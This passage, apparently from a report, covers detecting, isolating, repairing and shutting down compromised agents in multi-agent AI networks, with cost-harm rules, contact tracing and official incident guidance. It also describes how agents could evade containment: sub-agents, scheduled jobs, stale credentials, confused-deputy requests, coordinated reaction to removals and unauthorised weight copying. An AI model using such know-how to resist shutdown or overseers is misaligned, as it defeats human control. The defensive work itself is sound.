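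How often the network uses an agent is not a reliable measure of how much that agent contributes. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes agents that compete for tasks and judge one another's proposals. When the agents had no shared memory, the largest model had the highest Shapley value, a measure of contribution to the team, in every group of tasks, even where the system chose other agents more often to do the work. Part of its value came from judging proposals. Its value fell once the agents shared a memory, which suggests that shared records can make a team less dependent on its best member.

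Replaying old tasks can also miss things that exist only in the live network. In a drill, the operator disconnects an agent for a planned period and sees what stops. A drill might reveal that D's account is the only one that can approve a release, or that nobody notices D's absence until Friday because the team releases once a week. In an incident, that delay can give the operator time to examine D before its absence disrupts any work.

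### Spare coders and sole holders

An agent is redundant if other agents can do the same work with the same information and access. A sole holder has a skill, credential or memory that no other agent has. A3 and D run on similar software, and an operator could start a new copy of either in minutes, but the new D would also need permission to release code. A new M would start without its old notes unless a clean backup exists. In *NetAgent*, replacing the organised memory with plain notes lowered performance by 35.6 points, because the agent that made the final decision could no longer reconcile conflicting findings.

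If the remaining coders keep to their own tasks, the losses in the software team look like this:

| What the operator removes or isolates | Fixes released each week |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| A3 | 10 |
| A1 | 10 if A2 and A3 can send code through M, otherwise 6 |
| M | 12 at first, probably fewer once coders need old notes |
| P, T or D | 0 |
| P and M | 0 |
| A1 and B1 | 0 |
| The three B coders, quarantined as a group | 6 |

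Removing either the pair of agents that best breaks up the network or the pair that most lowers its largest eigenvalue stops every release. Quarantining the B coders lets half the work continue but leaves the other seven agents connected. How to weigh the lost work against the risk of infection is a separate decision.

### Whether the best spreaders are also the most useful agents

Operators face a harder choice when the agents best placed to spread an infection are also the ones the work depends on. The evidence mostly suggests that this is true of coordinators. Orchestrators and planners exchange messages with many other agents, and removing them badly hurt the network's work in both *Agents that Matter* and *GeoJSON Agents*. Faulty task-givers also did more damage than faulty workers in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

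Specialists are often exceptions to this pattern. Removing the coder lowered performance by more than 60 points in teams with no central agent, so its value came from its skill. In the software team, P has the highest betweenness, and no other agent's removal lowers performance more. But removing T or D lowers it just as much, even though T ranks only fourth for betweenness and D ties for last.

The reverse mismatch also occurs. Jiang and colleagues found agents that contributed little to the answer but had enough control over the workflow to bring the system down when attacked. These agents are good candidates for early removal if the remaining agents can still reach one another. D is the opposite case. The team can't release anything without D, and D can directly infect only T, but a compromised D could still send harmful code to every customer.

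## Weighing suspicion, exposure and cost

Once an operator has estimated how likely each agent is to be compromised, how much harm it could do and what its work is worth, one rule can combine the three. Remove agent i when

pᵢ × Hᵢ > Cᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the agent is compromised, Hᵢ is the harm expected if it is compromised and stays, and Cᵢ is the cost of losing it. H and C need the same units and the same period, such as the week an investigation might take. For the ten-agent software team, let one unit be a coder's weekly output of two fixes. Removing A3, one of six coders who do similar work, then costs 1. Removing P, which stops all 12 fixes, costs 6.

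Suppose any compromised agent would do 10 units of harm, and A3 and P each have a 20% chance of being compromised. The expected harm from keeping either agent is 2 units, which is more than the 1 unit lost by removing A3 but less than the 6 lost by removing P, so only A3 should be removed. The break-even probability is C/H, which is 10% for A3 and 60% for P. With the example detector, one flag implies a 49% probability of compromise, which justifies removing A3 but not P. Two independent flags imply 94%, which justifies removing either.

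An agent that stays can still have its access restricted. Suppose a person has to approve P's instructions before anyone acts on them, which costs 0.5 and prevents 40% of the harm. The expected losses are then:

| Chance that P is compromised | Leave P alone | Restrict P | Remove P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 20% | 2 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49% | 4.9 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 94% | 9.4 | 6.1 | 6 |

Restricting P has the lowest expected loss if the probability that it is compromised is between about 13% and 92%. The harm estimate is usually the least reliable input. If a compromised P would do 20 units of harm instead of 10, the probability above which removing it is better than leaving it alone falls from 60% to 30%.

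### Why agents can't be judged one at a time

The cost of removing an agent depends on which others have already been removed. Removing T adds 6 while P is running, but nothing once P is gone, because the team has already stopped releasing. If two agents are interchangeable, removing the second adds more than removing the first, because it leaves no spare.

The harm a compromised agent can do also depends on which agents the operator has already removed. A compromised M can infect A2 and B2, and through them every other agent. If the operator has already removed A2 and B2, M has no agents left to infect.

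The rule therefore has to compare whole sets of agents. For each set S, the operator adds up the harm still expected after removing S and the cost of losing all of S together, then picks the set with the smallest total. For a team this small, the hard part is estimating the harm and the cost.

### Tracing contacts from a known suspect

Rankings based on position alone assume that an infection could start anywhere. If a detector has flagged A2, the agents that A2 can reach soonest matter most.

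Health workers do something similar with contact tracing and ring vaccination. They find the people a patient has met, and often those people's contacts too, and vaccinate them to form a ring of immune people around the patient. This strategy helped eradicate smallpox. During the Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 in Kivu, Democratic Republic of the Congo, health workers used it to vaccinate more than 90,000 people, and the World Health Organization's preliminary estimate was that the vaccine was 97.5% effective. Ring vaccination depends on finding contacts quickly. Where that is too difficult, it can be better to vaccinate everyone in the area.

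Contact tracing among agents is easier if the system records what each one reads. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) built a controller that does this. When an alert flags a bad output, Airlock finds every agent that read it or read something derived from it. It can then fully quarantine those agents, pausing them and blocking their outputs, or look for a minimum-cost cut, which is the least costly set of restrictions that leaves no path from the bad data to any protected action, such as a command to a device. The cost includes any healthy work lost, but not contaminated work.

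The researchers compared Airlock with the controls in A2A, Google's software for connecting agents, on seven-agent workflows. They counted a run as clean if no contaminated agent carried out a protected action after the alert.

| Response | Clean runs | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
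| Minimum-cost cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent failed in 30 runs because other agents had already read its output. The last two rows differed by an average of only 2.9 percentage points in matched runs, which could be chance. The difference was much clearer in ten runs where contaminated agents kept starting new tasks. In those runs, the quarantine kept 54% of healthy work and the cut kept all of it.

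Tracing what agents had actually read also preserved much more work than relying on the planned workflow. In a larger set of 54 runs, stopping every agent downstream of the fault in the planned workflow was always clean but kept only 38% of healthy work. G-Safeguard's method of cutting a flagged agent's outgoing channels was clean in 12 of the 54 runs.

These tests favoured Airlock in some ways. The workers followed fixed scripts, the alerts identified the exact source, and the faults did not try to evade the controls. But in a real smart home run by language models, Airlock also blocked every wrong protected action after the alert. When the main planner there misread a calendar, the quarantine stopped the household assistant from answering any of six questions, while the cut let it answer five correctly.

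### Choosing where to stop the spread

Mathematicians study a simplified version of this decision called the firefighter problem, which Bert Hartnell introduced in 1995. *Making Life More Confusing for Firefighters* (2022) describes it using a fire that starts on one island in a group joined by bridges. Each turn, a firefighter protects one more island, and then the fire crosses to every unprotected neighbour. The aim is to save as many islands as possible. Like network dismantling, the problem is NP-complete on general networks.

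If A2 is on fire in the software team, an operator who can protect one agent per round should be able to save seven. If the operator protects A1 first, the fire spreads to A3 and M, and protecting B2 next stops it from spreading further. Protecting A1 and M at the same time would save eight, so acting in two steps loses one more agent.

*The Firebreak Problem* (Barnetson, Burgess and colleagues, 2019) studies the version in which the responder acts only once, choosing k nodes to separate as many others as possible from a known source. If the source has k or fewer neighbours, the best plan is to protect all of them. With a smaller budget the problem is hard in general, but not when every node has only a few edges, because then there are few enough combinations to check. But breaking a network into the most pieces without a known source is hard even when every node has exactly three edges.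 Knowing the source can therefore make the calculation easier as well as improve the result.

Both problems assume that fire crosses every open edge. Zhang and Prakash (2015), in *Data-Aware Vaccine Allocation over Large Networks*, allow each edge its own chance of infection. Given the nodes already infected and a budget of k vaccines, they want to minimise the expected number of infections at the end. Their method, DAVA, works like this:

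1. Merge all infected nodes into one. If a healthy node has two infected neighbours with infection chances a and b, its combined chance is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).
2. For each healthy node, find the others that the infection can reach only by passing through it.
3. Score the node by its chance of catching the infection, multiplied by the number of infections expected to follow from it, including its own.
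4. Vaccinate the node with the highest score, remove it from the graph, and repeat until the vaccines run out.

Zhang and Prakash tested DAVA and faster variants on six networks, including simulated contacts among half a million people in Portland, Oregon. With 300 people infected at the start and 2,000 vaccines, the faster variants kept over 75,000 more people healthy than vaccinating the best-connected people did. On some networks they saved up to ten times as many nodes as the alternatives. A method designed to lower the network's largest eigenvalue without using the list of infected nodes did well on only one network. DAVA's advantage shrank when the infection was less contagious.

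DAVA can still miss the best set because it chooses one node at a time. In one of Zhang and Prakash's examples, protecting a node saves five nodes on its own but six if another node is already protected. The same problem occurs in the software team. If A2 is infected and every contact infects, the best single choice is P, since that also saves T and D. DAVA then picks M. P and M are the pair that did best on position alone, but choosing them leaves A1 and A3 to be infected. If A1 and M were chosen instead, only A3 would become infected.

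DAVA also requires a known set of infected nodes, but an operator usually has only probabilities. In another paper, Zhang and Prakash extend the approach to a mix of confirmed and uncertain cases, which is closer to a list of agents with detector scores.

### What to do if A2 is the suspect

With A2 still running, three possible responses compare as follows:

| Response | Agents still exposed to A2 | Agents protected and running | Fixes released each week |
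|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A1 and M | A3 | P, T, D and the B coders, all connected | 6 |
| Remove P and M | A1 and A3 | the B coders; T and D separately | 0 |
| Cut P-A1 and M-B2 | A1, A3 and M | P, T, D and the B coders, all connected | 6 |

Removing A1 and M cuts off A2 and A3 and leaves six agents connected, including the planner. Removing only one of them would not help much, because A2 could still reach all the remaining agents through the other. Removing P and M leaves three coders in the infected group and splits the other agents, so no agent can release anything.

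Cutting the two edges protects the same six agents as removing A1 and M, without stopping any agent. Removing A1 and M closes five edges, three of which are inside the suspect group. Some dismantling research now works with edges for a similar reason. *Unveiling Explosive Vulnerability of Networks through Edge Collective Behavior* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2023) removes one edge at a time instead of all of a node's edges.

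If A2 turns out to be healthy, the operator only has to reopen the two channels, and A1, A3 and M have kept working in the meantime. But M now shares a group with A2 and could become infected. Cutting M-B2 must also include revoking B2's access to M's folder.

Cutting M-A2 instead of M-B2 would keep M on the protected side, but A2 may already have infected it. In the earlier example, one flag against A2 gave M about a 20% chance of being compromised. If a compromised M would do 10 units of harm on the protected side, the expected harm is 2. Losing M's notes for a week might do 0.5 units of harm, so it is better to cut M-B2 and leave M with the suspects. If a clean check of M lowered its chance of being compromised to about 3%, the expected harm would fall to 0.3, and it would be better to keep M on the protected side.

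Removing A2 by itself would be better than any of these responses if A2 had infected nobody. The other nine agents would stay connected and release ten fixes a week. The operator rarely knows this, and the cost of being wrong grows quickly. If every contact infects, the possible outcomes after each round are:

| Rounds since A2's infection | Agents reached | Edges to cut to protect the rest | Agents protected | Fixes released each week |
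|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4, in two pairs | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | none left to protect | 0 | 0 |

The cut at P-A1 and M-B2 works if the infection has spread for no more than one round. After the second round it has reached P and B2, and the operator can no longer save any releases. This is the worst case, in which every contact catches the infection. If only one contact in three caught it, A2 would infect one neighbour on average in the first round instead of three.

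A round may last only seconds. In a long-running smart-home test by Zhan and colleagues, 15 of 81 tasks were contaminated by the time a late alert arrived. Seven wrong lamp commands had gone out. Another 13 could still be prevented, the first of them due 7.6 seconds later. Airlock therefore counts a restriction as useful only if it is expected to take effect before the action it is meant to stop. When the researchers added a four-second delay, a version that ignored timing let a wrong action through in one of 12 runs, while the version that considered timing let none through.

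### Dismantling when some agents cost more

If the operator has no suspect, cost can still change which agents to remove. In *Generalized Network Dismantling*, Ren, Gleinig and colleagues (2018) give each node i a removal cost wᵢ and look for the set S with the smallest total cost whose removal leaves no connected component larger than a chosen size. Ordinary network dismantling is the special case in which every node costs the same.

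The method first splits the network in half, preferring boundaries where the nodes have low removal costs. It then removes a low-cost set of nodes that touches every edge across the boundary, and repeats the process inside each half.

Taking cost into account can change how removal methods rank. In a test on a social network, Ren and colleagues set each node's cost by its number of edges and aimed to shrink the largest component to 80% of its original size. The loop-removing method by Braunstein and colleagues removed only 5% of the nodes, but these included the hubs and accounted for 40% of the edges. For the same cost, random removal shrank the component to 75%, and Ren and colleagues' method shrank it to 62%. The difference was larger for the world's airports, where cost was the number of passengers. To reach the 80% target, Ren and colleagues' method closed airports that handled 6% of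 passengers, compared with 25% for the loop-removing method.

The choice of algorithm may matter less than a final check for unnecessary removals. *Embedding-aided network dismantling* (Osat, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on 50 real networks when all nodes cost the same to remove, when a node's cost depends on its number of connections, and when edges are removed instead of nodes. After a final step reversed unnecessary removals, all the methods except random removal performed almost equally well.

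These methods add up the costs of individual nodes, which can badly mislead an operator. Suppose the operator wants to leave no group larger than three in the software team. Coders cost 1 each, M costs 0.5, and P, T and D cost 6 each. Adding these costs gives 2.5 for removing A1, B1 and M, compared with 6.5 for removing P and M. But without A1 and B1, the other four coders have no route to P, so the team loses all 12 fixes and the true cost is at least 6.

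No plan that meets this target can release anything. A release needs P, T, D and at least one coder, so the limit has to be four or more. It makes sense to check what the remaining groups can still do before deciding how small they should be.

### When to stop everything

Stopping all ten agents loses 6 units a week in releases, no more than removing P alone. Removing only P does let the coders keep writing fixes for later, even without a planner. If the operator has already decided to stop P, T or D for a few days, stopping the other agents too may add little to the loss.

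Fast spread is one reason to choose quickly which agents to remove, since the best choice may change while an operator spends an hour finding it. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) models agents that chat in pairs, and proves that the share infected keeps rising whenever the chance of infection is more than twice the chance of recovery. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents continued inherited harmful work in 40–95% of cases. If infections succeeded even 40% of the time, agents would need at least a 20% chance of recovery per round to avoid this condition.

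Warnings can also be hard to interpret in time. According to Zhan and colleagues' account of the OpenAI incident of July 2026, monitoring flagged the agents' activity, but its significance was not apparent and the run continued.

An unreliable map is another reason, because a partial cut works only if the operator knows every channel across it. Suppose the operator cuts P-A1 and M-B2 and pauses the four agents on A2's side. This costs 3 units a week, or 3 less than stopping everyone. If u is the chance that an unknown channel crosses the cut and H is the harm that would follow, stopping everyone is better when

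p × u × H > 3,

where p is the chance that A2 is compromised. With p at 49% and H at 10, u must exceed 61%. If H is 100, 6% is enough. Agents that share containers, accounts or folders could easily have a 6% chance of an overlooked channel.

Late records cause similar trouble. When Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents across as many as 63 simulated sites, Airlock's records fell up to 91 seconds behind. Only one of 22 runs was clean after the alert, because the controller learned of actions after they had already happened.

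Irreversible harm, such as leaked customer data or hostile code on customers' machines, raises H, and an average may be the wrong way to weigh it. An operator might refuse even a 1% chance of such harm however much the work is worth, much as Airlock treats protected actions as ones that contaminated agents must never take. Sometimes a narrower stop is enough. Pausing D keeps hostile code away from customers while the coders build up fixes for later release. In Zhan and colleagues' 54 runs, blocking every protected action was always clean and kept 65% of healthy work. But the infection can still spread among the agents, and data can still leave by another route.

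### Reasons not to stop

Stopping everything at the first flag would make the software team almost unusable. If each healthy agent has a 5% chance of a false alarm per check, and the errors are independent, checking ten healthy agents produces at least one flag about 40% of the time.

It would also give attackers an easy way to do damage. Someone who learned the policy could make the team lose 6 units a week by making P look suspicious, without hijacking it, and could do it again after every restart. Any rule that removes an agent based only on another agent's report has the same problem. An operator can require a second kind of evidence before a long shutdown, and use a short pause to collect it. In a five-day week, the team would lose 1.2 units if all of it paused for one day and could resume where it stopped.

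Ren and colleagues warn that dismantling, used in the wrong context, can damage a network that works properly. They want it used only by legitimate people and for legitimate purposes. For an agent network, that includes deciding who may order a shutdown.

Some work is dangerous to interrupt. If D stops halfway through a release, some servers may run the new version and others the old one, with a database that works with neither. An agent removed while it controls a pump or a heater can leave it switched on. The harm from removing such an agent depends on when it is removed, and can be much greater than the loss of a normal week's work. The operator can list these tasks beforehand and give each one a safe stopping point, or have a person take over.

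Restarting is also risky because it can repeat work already done. Zhan and colleagues tested a control in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. The control returns a workflow to a point before the fault and runs it again. It prevented wrong actions after the alert, but repeated 111 tasks and 25 actions in the outside world. Repeating a payment does harm, unlike switching on a lamp twice.

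## Carrying out the removal

Once an operator has decided which agents to cut off, they can do it in several ways, listed below from least to most drastic. Suppose the suspect in the ten-agent software team is A2.

| What the operator does | What can still do harm | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the other agents to ignore A2 | A2 itself, which keeps its tools, credentials and access to M's folder | Any logs that A2 can alter |
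| Cuts one edge, A2-M | A2, which can still reach M by way of A1, P and the B coders | Any logs that A2 can alter |
| Quarantines A2 | Notes and files A2 has already shared, and jobs it has already scheduled | Little, if A2 can't edit its own logs |
| Replaces A2 with a clean copy | Shared notes and files, and the weakness that let the attacker in | A2's private memory, unless someone saves it first |
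| Stops A2's program | Valid credentials, scheduled jobs, sub-agents and shared files | Anything that existed only in working memory |
| Revokes A2's credentials | Open sessions, and requests A2 makes to other agents if it is still running | Little, unless investigators need the same accounts |
| Withdraws every agent built on A2's model | Poisoned files and memories, which the next model will read | Working memory of all those agents, and possibly the means to reproduce the fault |

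No single measure fully removes an agent. Telling the other agents to ignore A2 is especially weak, because it relies on each of them following that instruction even when A2 sends a persuasive message. Software that drops A2's messages before they arrive is more reliable.

Withdrawing a whole model makes sense if someone has tampered with its weights. If all ten agents share the model, withdrawing it stops every release until the operator has a replacement. The model's developer may also be able to restrict its use. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an early framework for restricting models already in use, recommends that leading developers build the capacity to do this. Such restrictions are largely unenforceable for open-source models, which the framework excludes, so each operator would have to withdraw those separately.

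### Credentials, sub-agents and scheduled jobs

An agent can keep its access after the operator has withdrawn permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a customer support agent whose system checked permissions only at startup. After an attacker compromised one of its components, the agent could still use old approvals to reach sensitive account functions. An operator who takes an agent off the list of approved users may therefore also have to end that agent's open sessions.

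The agencies also warn about secret keys that several agents share. If A1, A2 and A3 use the same key, revoking it stops all three, while leaving it valid lets A2 continue. Giving each agent its own key beforehand avoids this choice.

Even with no credentials, A2 could ask a more trusted agent to act for it. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. If A2 persuades D to release hostile code, the logs will show an ordinary release by D. So the operator has to cut A2's communication channels as well as its access.

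Some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task, and these may keep running after their parent stops. A job that A2 scheduled for midnight may also run after A2 stops. The software that manages agents often restarts any program that stops unexpectedly, so the operator should turn off automatic restarts before stopping A2.

### Repairing agents instead of cutting them off

INFA-Guard, a method Zhou and colleagues published in January 2026, repairs sources and infected agents differently. After each round of conversation, it estimates each agent's probability of being a source and its probability of being infected. If an agent looks infected but has no suspicious neighbour, INFA-Guard either clears it or reclassifies one of its neighbours.

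INFA-Guard then replaces each source with a copy of the agent least likely to be a source, and the copy keeps the original's connections. Infected agents stay in the network, but a language model removes harmful content from their replies. Zhou and colleagues expect these agents to recover as healthy messages come to outnumber harmful ones.

INFA-Guard's replacement copies the other agent's role, memory and tools as well as its model. That is fine when all the agents are answering the same question. But if T were the source in the software team, INFA-Guard might replace it with a second A3, leaving the team with a coder where it needs a tester. To avoid this, an operator would have to keep a clean copy of T.

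*PropGuard*, from May 2026, repairs the conversation itself:

1. Draw a graph with a separate node for each agent in each round, so that A2 in round one and A2 in round two are different nodes.
2. Score every response with a small detector. Starting from the most suspicious ones, a trained inspector model follows the connections to see where harmful influence may have come from or gone.
3. Decide which of these nodes are harmful, and whether the trouble came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.
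4. Repair the harmful nodes that have no harmful node before them. This can mean suppressing an instruction, cleaning a memory, rerunning a tool or writing a new response.
5. Replay the later steps that depended on the repaired ones.

Suppose A2 reads a hostile web page in round one, M stores A2's note in round two, and B2 uses the note in round three. PropGuard would repair A2's step and then have M and B2 redo their own steps.

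The table compares both methods with G-Safeguard, which cuts the outgoing channels of flagged agents. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of tasks on which the network as a whole resisted the attack. All figures are averages over five attack tests.

| Test | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFA-Guard's own tests, random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents | 45%, 56% | 17%, 83% | 11%, 90% | not tested |
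| PropGuard's own tests, chains | 38%, 63% | 21%, 81% | 20%, 81% | 10%, 89% |
| PropGuard's own tests, trees | 40%, 64% | 20%, 81% | 19%, 81% | 10%, 92% |

Plain cutting achieved most of the improvement. In the first row, it raised the share of tasks that resisted the attack by 27 percentage points, and INFA-Guard added another seven. That extra benefit disappeared in PropGuard's tests, where INFA-Guard and G-Safeguard did about equally well. On maths questions in tree-shaped networks, attacks succeeded slightly more often with INFA-Guard (26.7%) than with no defence (23.3%). Attacks succeeded half as often with PropGuard as with either rival, but only its developers' tests show this.

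It's also hard to tell how much of any difference comes from the repair, because each method uses its own detector. Zhou and colleagues tested another defence, AgentXposed, in a mode that expels suspects. With GPT-4o-mini agents, it lowered the average attack success rate only from 45% to 40%, and raised the rate on maths questions from 18% to 36%. G-Safeguard also cuts off suspects and did much better, so AgentXposed was probably choosing the wrong agents. A fairer comparison would give every method the same list of suspects.

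Repair should have a larger advantage where agents have unique jobs, as T and D do, but nobody seems to have measured this directly. Most of these tests used questions that any agent could answer.

More selective pruning also preserves more of the network's work. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how risky each agent is and how easily each edge carries an attack, then prunes the riskiest edges and isolates compromised groups. With agents built on GPT-4o, this reduced toxicity by 58% while the success rate stayed above 90%. Cutting P-A1 and M-B2 in the software team follows the same idea.

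TopoSHIELD's 58% reduction leaves 42% of the toxicity, which may be acceptable for offensive messages but not for leaked passwords. Its result can't be ranked against the other two because toxicity and attack success are different measures.

INFA-Guard and PropGuard work mainly on agents' messages and memory, and neither can recall a sent email or reverse a payment. INFA-Guard rewrites an infected agent's replies but does not clean its stored memory, so a malicious note left there could influence the agent again.

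### The order of work

Whether the operator repairs agents or removes them, some steps have to come before others:

1. **Preserve the logs.** Copy the suspects' logs, messages and memories to storage that no agent can write to. If there is time, save the state of each running program too.
2. **Cut outward channels and credentials.** Start with access to the internet, customers and live servers, where harm is hardest to reverse. Then revoke keys and end open sessions.
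3. **Stop the agents.** Include their sub-agents, and cancel any jobs they have scheduled.
4. **Clean the shared artifacts.** Find everything the suspects wrote since the earliest likely time of compromise. Keep a copy as evidence, then delete it or restore an older version.
5. **Restart from a known-good state.** Use versions from before the compromise, issue new credentials, and reconnect the agents a few at a time.

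If the operator cleaned M's folder before stopping A2, A2 could write the hostile note again. If the operator restarted A2 before cleaning the folder, the new A2 could read the old note. Files that load at startup need the most care, because agents in *Mind Viruses* passed on infectious text far more often when they had saved it in such files.

The first two steps can conflict, because data may keep leaving while someone copies logs. When harm is clearly happening, it makes sense to cut the outward channels first, since closing a network connection destroys much less evidence than stopping a program.

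Preparation can remove most of the conflict. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends that teams send logs to a separate platform protected from tampering and practise capturing disk images, files and memory quickly. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggests combining agents' logs, including reasoning traces and tool use, into one readable record of the whole system. PropGuard needs much the same information to trace an infection.

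Finding a known-good state can be difficult. Suppose a detector flags A2 on Thursday, and the logs show that it read a hostile page on Tuesday. Restoring M from Wednesday's backup could bring back the hostile note. Monday's backup is safer, but restoring it loses three days of notes from healthy agents, and B2 may have written code that depends on those notes. Jing and colleagues conclude that shared memory and connections between agents make such rollbacks much harder than with a single agent.

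Some effects of an agent's actions need a person to repair them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Restarting the assistant would not put the customer back on the list, so the operator also needs a record of what agents did outside the network.

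### Cutting all suspects at once or one at a time

Security teams have long faced a similar choice with human intruders. If they lock one stolen account, the intruder may notice, switch to another account and erase logs. Teams sometimes watch quietly until they think they have found every way in, then close them all at once, although the intruder can keep stealing data in the meantime.

Whether to start removing agents immediately or wait depends on whether anyone or anything would react to the first removal. Infectious text in a shared file can't react, so there is no reason to wait. An outside attacker who controls A2 would probably notice losing contact with it. Agents that have deviated together might also change their behaviour when one of them is removed.

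A simple rule compares the two risks. Waiting to cut all suspects together is better when

s × L > h × w,

where s is the chance that cutting one suspect warns the others, L is the extra harm that would follow, h is the harm per day while the operator waits, and w is the number of days. As before, one unit of harm equals a coder's weekly output. If s is 30% and L is 20 units, acting too early has an expected cost of 6 units. If the compromised agents do 2 units of harm a day, waiting is worthwhile for up to three days. If they do 6 units an hour, it is worthwhile for less than an hour.

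The rule favours waiting too much because it ignores further infections. In the worst case, those infections would end the software team's releases after two rounds.

Waiting also may not produce a complete list. If five agents are compromised and the operator has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all five is 0.9^5, or 59%. In the remaining 41% of cases, the coordinated removal misses at least one compromised agent and may warn those it misses.

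For many agent networks, pausing every agent at once is better than either approach. An operator can often pause ten programs within seconds and resume them later, whereas a company can't suspend all its staff while investigators search for an intruder. In the example, pausing the software team for a day loses 1.2 units, while waiting a day causes 2 units of harm. Pausing all the agents together also gives them no chance to react to one another's removal.

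The operator can then examine the saved records and resume agents as they are cleared. If there is too little evidence to judge the paused agents, the operator could run a few suspects in quarantine, with no channels to the outside, and watch what they try to do.

A pause works best if all the agents' outside traffic passes through one gateway that the operator can close. If the operator instead stopped ten agents by hand, at 30 seconds each, the last would keep running for four and a half minutes after the first had stopped. A pause can't stop copies or scheduled jobs on someone else's machines, and it is unsuitable for agents that are in the middle of a release or controlling equipment.

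### Official guidance on stopping agents

Governments published three relevant documents in 2026, each covering a different part of the problem. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance published in May by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, is mostly about limiting damage beforehand. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by the AI company TinyFish, and asks each organisation to fit its measures to its existing security model and risk tolerance.

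The October document deals with agents that go wrong without an attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), from the US standards institute and two US security agencies, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies now call advanced AI "super intelligence" or SI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes *Key Practices* as the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where developers test models.

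The agencies define an incident as significant actions that break an operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. The definition excludes actions caused primarily by injected instructions or a deliberate backdoor. But an operator who sees A2 send files to a stranger may not know for hours whether instructions on a web page caused this, so it is safer to prepare one response that works whether or not an attacker was involved.

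The agencies recommend mechanisms with automated enforcement that can rapidly block or terminate agents as soon as someone detects an incident. They list collecting and analysing evidence before shutting down the undesired activity, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises the response stage in the same order, joining the steps with "then". That order is a poor reason to let harm continue while someone collects logs.

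Several of the agencies' other recommendations would make a cut easier to carry out:

- Limit communication between agents to intended channels, and use fresh infrastructure for each run where possible.
- Map the ways an agent could persist or communicate without permission, especially any channel for copying model weights or running a model unmonitored.
- Send all necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway.
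- Run drills for detection, response and recovery.

CISA's November 30 alert is about outside attackers who use AI agents to break into organisations, but its advice on speed also applies to an operator's own agents. CISA recommends naming people who are authorised to carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. Eddy (2026) also highlights this advance authorisation in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

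The alert gives no rule for choosing which systems to cut off, or whether to make one coordinated cut or several smaller ones. The October practices leave much of that choice to each organisation, which has to write a policy matching responses to scenarios and set its own severity scores. The agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a starting point: three classes of severity, with responses in proportion to each.

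For the software team, a policy based on the earlier estimates of suspicion and cost might look like this:

| What happens | Action approved in advance | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| One flag against a coder | Quarantine that coder and check its recent contacts | Engineer on duty |
| One flag against P | Have a person approve P's instructions | Engineer on duty |
| Two independent flags against P | Preserve the logs, revoke P's credentials and stop it | Team lead |
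| Unexplained data leaving the network | Close the gateway and pause all ten agents, once any release in progress reaches a safe stopping point | Anyone on duty |

The last row lets a junior engineer act at night without waiting for permission. A false alarm would delay at most a day's releases if the policy also requires someone senior to review the pause by the next morning.

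## How criminal and terrorist networks reorganize after removals

After a removal, the remaining members of a network can find replacements, communicate differently or carry on in smaller groups. Police and armies have removed members of criminal and terrorist networks for decades, and research on those removals is the longest record of what tends to follow. But it is about people, and only some of the reasons their networks recover apply to AI agents.

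### Arrests on a map that never changes

The simplest studies delete people from a fixed map and measure how well connected the rest remain. Cavallaro, De Meo and colleagues did this in *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks through Data Analysis* (2020), with the two maps from a Sicilian Mafia investigation that Ficara and colleagues also used. Each map has about 100 people, with 256 edges on the meetings map and 124 on the phone map. The researchers simulated single arrests and raids that removed five people at once. Removing the roughly five people (about 5%) with the highest betweenness reduced connectivity by 70%.

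Raids did no better than single arrests on nearly every measure. Cavallaro and colleagues attribute this to their data, which contain no information on how the clans rebuilt their communications after arrests. Arresting people together is mainly meant to give the others no time to reorganise, and that benefit can't appear on a fixed map of the network. The result therefore doesn't help an operator decide whether to cut all suspect agents at once.

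In 2022 Ficara and colleagues used the maps to compare targeting by position with targeting by role. Of the seven strategies they tested, three removed people by degree, betweenness or closeness, three removed people with a given role (entrepreneurs, soldiers, or the caporegimes who each command a crew of soldiers), and one removed people at random. Targeting by position broke up both networks after about 20 removals, and betweenness worked best. Removing caporegimes was the only role strategy that came close. The paper's results section describes the other role strategies as no better than random, but its conclusion describes them as far better.

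This comparison favours position because all three of its measures of success are based on connection. Arresting the only person who can rig a public tender might end a clan's business without splitting its network. In the ten-agent software team, removing D stops every release but leaves the other nine agents connected.

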